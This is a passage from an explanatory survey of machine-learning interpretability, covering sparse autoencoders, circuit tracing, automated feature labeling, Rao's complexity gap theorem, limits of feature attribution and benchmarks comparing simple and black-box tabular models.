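Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret. The ratings also test only whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. Someone relying on the feature to flag the concept would need to know this.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, a tiny part of the dictionary but far more than most people would want to read. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Reading labels for the remaining 12 million or so, at one per second, would take more than four months.

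The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. We can't infer from this how much of the model's behavior is unexplained, because a small part of the activations can have a large effect on the output.

### Interactions between extracted features

An autoencoder describes activations as a sum of features, but the features' effects on the next layer don't always add up. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the output is 1. The output would be 3 with only the first feature, 0 with only the second, and 0 with neither. By the definition used for the loan tree, the interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2.

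*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much interactions between features matter. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for several layers. The paper uses crosscoders trained on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. For each neuron and input, the paper identifies the feature with the largest effect and counts the contributions of all the others as interaction.

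In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to each neuron. In the model's second layer, keeping just that feature at every neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full crosscoder reproduced. When the researchers penalized the other contributions during training, the share preserved rose to 63%. A moderate penalty hardly increased the reconstruction error, though a strong one did.

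This measure is stricter than the usual definition of an interaction. If two features contribute 3 and 2 and the neuron outputs 5, their effects add, so they don't interact in the usual sense, but the measure still counts the 2. It measures the error from explaining a neuron by a single feature, which is more useful for judging readability than for counting true interactions.

The paper's original aim was to use a crosscoder to prove that a model performs well. A good explanation should make such a proof shorter than running the model on every example. But the errors were too large for a useful proof about the whole model. Even with all its features, the crosscoder reproduced only 13% of the model's performance in the last layer, down from over 90% in the first.

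### Tracing a prediction

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* tries to show how features produce one another. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace the original model's neurons with the transcoder and graph which features contributed to a prediction. They keep the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effects between features linear.

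Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, reports that the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token for 50% of prompts. To explain the model's behavior on a particular prompt, researchers can add the transcoder's errors back in, creating what Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls a local replacement model. This restores the original outputs exactly, but the errors are unlabeled, so anything that passes through them remains unexplained. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

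A graph can also predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. Suppose a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first working out "Texas" and then "Austin". Because a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, it could link "Dallas" straight to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this shortcut in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The usual penalty for active features encouraged it, since skipping the intermediate step requires one fewer active feature. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

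### Labeling features automatically

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Typically, the model is given the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that also tests its labels. For each proposed label, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it.

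After up to four revisions, a revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if an original and four revisions were all equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label described "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the agents found that the feature responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both remained plausible, so the system marked it as having several meanings. Sparse autoencoder features can evidently have multiple meanings, the same problem that neurons have.

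Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a concept has one meaning or many. Alshami and colleagues examined concepts that image models had learned without labels, many of them found with sparse autoencoders. A measure based on written descriptions of the relevant image regions suggested that the concepts had many meanings. Their own measure, which groups the regions by visual similarity, suggested that most had only one, as earlier studies with human judges had found.

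### Simpler methods

Several results from 2025 cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for practical tasks. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, linear probes (linear models trained on labeled activations) did better than sparse-autoencoder features, including on new kinds of requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. On the AxBench benchmark, the difference between average activations with and without a concept detected the concept better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting was better at changing the model's behavior.

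These comparisons favor simple methods in one respect, because a probe can be trained only after someone has named the concept and collected examples. A dictionary can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, such as the one for informal French. When the concept is already known, though, a probe takes fewer resources and appears to be more reliable.

### Are these the network's real units?

The best evidence that extracted features are more than convenient summaries comes from experiments that change them. Templeton and colleagues report that features respond to abstract concepts and can cause related behavior when researchers alter their strength. Many respond to the same idea in different languages, and in both text and images. An arbitrary way of dividing up the activations would be unlikely to have these properties.

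But a direction can influence behavior without being one of the units the network uses. The training objective also rewards combining features that often occur together, even if the network stores them separately. In the example with two neurons, suppose Korean text and citations often occur together. If the autoencoder described them perfectly as two features with a strength of 2 each, the penalty would be 0.4. A single dictionary entry for "Korean text with a citation" would describe the same activations with a strength of 2 and a penalty of 0.2. The features we find also depend partly on λ and the size of the dictionary, which are not properties of the network we want to explain.

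The safest approach is probably to treat features as hypotheses about the network and to trust each one only as far as experiments support it. Some of Anthropic's latest work helps researchers choose which features to test. Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will affect behavior. A July paper, listed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. Tracking that small set would be far easier than reading a whole dictionary of features, but it would leave most of the processing unexplained.

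### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network whose neurons are easier to interpret, so that no separate dictionary is needed. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models in which training forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark, the parts of the network that performed the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

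Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents could label neurons in such sparse models as well as features from autoencoders. A neuron is also part of the model's own computation, so there is no reconstruction error, though it can still have several meanings. The main drawback is that sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. They also can't directly explain an existing large model.

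## Does greater complexity always mean less understanding?

Large trees, long lists of interactions and dictionaries with millions of features all suggest that people must understand a model less as it grows. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) argues mathematically that some loss is unavoidable, treating an explanation as a surrogate model and examining how closely it can match the original.

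### The complexity gap theorem

Rao measures the complexity of a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can translate one language into another. No procedure can calculate K(f) for every model, so the measure is more useful in proofs than in practice.

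The complexity gap theorem concerns an explanation g that is much simpler than the model:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. Suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

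Rao then derives a trade-off between error and complexity. Let ε(k) be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. Allowing longer explanations can only reduce ε(k), and it reaches zero once k equals K(f). If k is below K(f) − c, then

ε(k) ≥ the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one

If a lender's decision is coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, this difference is 1, so the explanation is completely wrong about at least one possible applicant. If the output is a score in whole points, the explanation is off by at least one point for some input. If the score can take any value between 0 and 1, the smallest difference is zero, so the bound rules nothing out.

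### How much one disagreement matters

The bound does not increase with the gap in complexity. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns at least $40,000 and refuses everyone else, but reverses the decision for 1,000 people picked at random from ten million possible applicants. A program needs about 15,000 bits just to list these people, so the model is far more complex than the income rule. Yet the income rule matches the model's decision for 99.99% of the applicants.

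Now suppose the lender has twenty yes-or-no features and tosses a coin once for each of the 1,048,576 combinations to decide whether to approve applicants who have it. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, a tiny number compared with the number of possible sets of decisions. Almost certainly, none of these programs predicts more than 52% of the decisions correctly. The theorem gives the same bound for both lenders, even though a short explanation is nearly perfect for the first and barely better than guessing for the second.

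A useful model cannot be entirely random, because then it could not predict new cases. It must contain some regularity that an explanation can describe, but the theorem does not establish how much.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. This conclusion depends on the minimum error becoming substantial as models grow more complex, which the theorem does not establish. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy because it requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but interpreting an output does not require a short copy of the whole model.

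Another of Rao's results concerns smooth models, whose output changes only gradually. We can always explain such a model by dividing each feature's range into steps and listing one output for each combination. With ten steps, three features give 1,000 combinations and twenty features give 10²⁰. Rao takes this as a reason why models with many features are hard to explain, but some of these models may have explanations much shorter than the list. A linear model with 1,000 features, for example, needs only 1,000 weights and a constant. Rao also shows that the list itself can be much shorter when the data vary in only a few ways. If 1,000 features always stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, the list's length grows with an exponent of ten instead of 1,000.

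### Short descriptions and easy ones

The size of a model can be a misleading measure of its complexity. For example, the parity rule "approve if an odd number of the twenty features is true" fits on one line, but a decision tree for it needs over a million tests. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function, however we write it down, so the tree is about as complex as the one-line rule. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of the tree, which the one-line rule provides.

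Rao estimates a tree's complexity from its number of nodes and a neural network's from its number of weights, but these estimates are only upper limits. A later result in the paper assumes that size and Kolmogorov complexity rise roughly together, and parity is a counterexample. A network with billions of weights might have a short exact description too, but there is no general method for finding it.

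A very short description of a model may not help anyone understand it. Suppose a program of a few thousand lines learns chess by playing against itself. If it always starts from the same random seed, those lines determine every weight in the finished network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the training program. But nobody could learn from this program why the network prefers one move to another. Conversely, anyone can use a telephone directory, even though it takes millions of bits to describe.

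People also rarely need an explanation that reproduces the whole model. A short statement such as "Anyone who earns at least $40,000 and has a guarantor gets the loan" can be exactly true of a model with a million other rules. Rao's theorem does not apply to this statement because it makes no prediction for anyone else. Such statements are again hard to find, since finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a single tree.

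### What additive explanations cannot tell us

Explanations that give each feature one number have a different limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including integrated gradients, that share two properties with Shapley values. First, the numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for a reference group. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

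A user might want to know how the prediction would change if one feature, such as income, rose or fell by up to a certain amount. The theorem applies under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the reference group must include values outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to produce any of the behaviors the user wants to distinguish, and to be piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

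Take any two behaviors within the range, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. For every rule that chooses between them from the numbers alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that a rule recognizes the first behavior, and sensitivity is the probability that it recognizes the second, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin toss scores ½ on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

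The proof keeps the model's behavior fixed within the range and changes it outside that range until the feature gets any number we like. For example, suppose income is the only feature. An applicant earns $50,000, while half of the reference group earns $20,000 and half earns $100,000. Income's number is then the applicant's score minus the group's average score.

| Model | Score at $20,000 | Score at $50,000 | Score at $100,000 | Number for income | Effect of a small raise |
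|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 | Score rises |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | Score falls |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | No change |

In model B, more income always lowers the score, yet income gets a positive number. A number of zero can mislead too, because the score can still change steeply near the applicant's income. Bilodeau and colleagues criticize a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others for taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

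The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, whether they were used to judge if a feature should be raised or lowered or if it mattered at all. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the current input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but these tests used single pixels as features, and few people would want to know the effect of a small change to one pixel.

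The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behavior. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. For larger ones, we can change the feature and run the model again. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a model responds to ten pixels that might contain a watermark. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature would need only about five runs, so the number of runs rises steeply with the number of features. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, since the runs could otherwise miss a narrow spike.

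SHAP values divide up the difference between a prediction and an average. They aren't wrong, but they don't measure what would happen if a feature changed. This problem can occur in a model with only one feature and a few bends in its curve, so it doesn't come from the model's size.

### Are simple models accurate enough?

Rudin responds to pessimism about explaining complex models by arguing that we often don't need them. Rudin and colleagues write that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data, and that in practice combining messy data with complicated black boxes leads to worse decisions. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, also doubt that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on many datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand that predates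 the current debate and found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Rudin explains this with the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if the data allow a great many models to predict almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible for a lender, because repayment depends partly on chance events, such as illness, that no model can predict from an application form. The models then differ mostly in details that matter little for accuracy.

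However, a large Rashomon set does not always contain a simple model. If we reverse any 1% of the answers in the parity tree for twenty features, the resulting tree is still 99% accurate. There are an enormous number of such trees, but each needs over a million leaves, because a path that skips even one feature is no more accurate than guessing. We have to find out for each dataset whether a simple model exists.

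Billa and colleagues provide some evidence by benchmarking interpretable models on 137 tables with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. The choice of model mattered a lot for numerical outcomes. Explainable boosting machines, which add up curves and pairwise effects, ranked first, while linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting led only slightly, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much for the researchers to rank them reliably. This fits Rudin's view that algorithms often perform similarly, at least for decisions such as approving a loan. But the benchmark includes no black boxes, so it cannot show what people give up by avoiding them.

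In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compares both kinds of model on six tables. The first three rows show prediction errors, where lower is better. The last three show AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where higher is better.

| Table | Linear | Curves | Curves and pairs | BAM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 | 0.469 |
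| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.838 |
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.823 |

The columns for curves show explainable boosting machines without and with pairwise effects, and the boosted trees are XGBoost, a popular black-box model. With pairwise effects, explainable boosting matched or slightly beat XGBoost on four of the six datasets. On the other two, XGBoost's error was 5% lower for wine and 18% lower for bicycle rentals. Koike used XGBoost's default settings, and tuning would probably have improved its results.

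Explainable boosting can also be hard to read. By default, it allows five times as many pairs as features, so the bicycle rental model, with 13 features, could have 13 curves and 65 heatmaps. Koike argues that the curves are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. BAM, Koike's alternative, uses 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two features. It is much easier to inspect, but on the three tables with numerical outcomes its errors were 8% to 34% higher than those of explainable boosting with pairs. The trade-off that Rudin doubts may therefore reappear when we compare readable models with each other.

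Simple models do less well in larger comparisons. TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tables, ranks methods with Elo scores, as in chess. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000, and according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method that leads another by 400 points wins about 91% of the comparisons between them. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of a linear model scored 919 and LightGBM, another kind of boosted trees, scored 1,532.

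*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that Elo scores can exaggerate small differences, because every comparison has equal weight. The benchmark also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's on each table, averaged over all tables. It was 30.6% for the linear model and 8.3% for LightGBM. If the linear model had an error of 10, the best method would typically have an error of about 7.

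The best black boxes have since moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network with 220 million parameters, trained in advance on artificial tables. It scores 1,866 with an improvability of 7.0%, while LightGBM scores 1,404 with 16.4%. In *TabAbax* (2026), another such network, Kumo-Tabular, scores 1,957. These scores depend on which methods are compared, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

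Even improvability can make a negligible difference look large. Jäger and colleagues found that most of the gap between TabPFN-3.5 and one competitor came from two tables on which both were almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.997. Their ranking leaves out additive models and small trees, so it does not show how far behind the best readable models are.

Most algorithms perform similarly on many individual tables, but the claim that they do so on tables in general now looks too strong. The only way to find out whether it holds for a particular table is to train a simple model and compare it with a more complex one. Where the simple model is about as accurate, the complex one makes the predictions harder to understand for little or no benefit. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), simple models are least likely to match complex ones on data dominated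 by interactions among many features.

### Images and text

Rudin and colleagues also argue that interpretable models can solve even the hardest benchmarks in computer vision. But the models that do well on photographs are more complex than a decision tree for loans. Their readable last step depends on a large neural network, as it does in the concept bottleneck models for birds, so leakage is a risk.

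Models that are readable from the pixels up are much less accurate than complex models, even on handwritten digits, as the decision trees trained on MNIST showed. The Rashomon argument is weak here because nearly all accurate models depend on combinations of many pixels. Some text problems are easier. For example, a linear model that counts words may be enough to sort emails by topic. But no known model that a person could read can summarize an article or answer open-ended questions.

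### Explanations for machines to read

Perhaps another program could analyze models that are too large for people to understand. Rao lists this among the options for regulators, who could accept that people won't understand some models and develop notions of interpretability that work better at scale. Software already finds short reasons in decision trees with thousands of leaves, and language models propose labels for features inside neural networks. An AI system might analyze the million tests in the parity tree and report that it checks whether an odd number of features are true.

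How much we have to trust the AI depends on what it claims. We can confirm the claim about parity by running the tree on all 1,048,576 combinations, which takes a computer seconds. If the AI reports that a lender refuses some high earners without debts, it can give an example, which we can check by running the model once. The claim that the lender never refuses such people is harder to check, because no number of examples can prove it. A small program can check every leaf of a single tree, but a complete check of a large neural network is often impractical.

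Many useful answers are vaguer than these. "The model mostly relies on income" can't be tested exactly, so a person has to trust the AI's judgment about what counts as "mostly". The AI may also omit something important because it didn't notice it or because nobody asked. If the AI is itself a black box, there are now two models we don't understand instead of one. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting known faults in models and measuring how many the AI finds, though an AI that finds planted faults may still miss unfamiliar ones.

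We can also test whether the AI's summary predicts what the model does on new cases. If 3,000 random checks turn up no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that the summary is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But the lender's model reverses its decision for 1,000 people out of ten million, so the summary "approve anyone who earns at least $40,000" would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 checks. An auditor who relied on those checks would probably miss an error that a refused applicant who earns $60,000 would notice.
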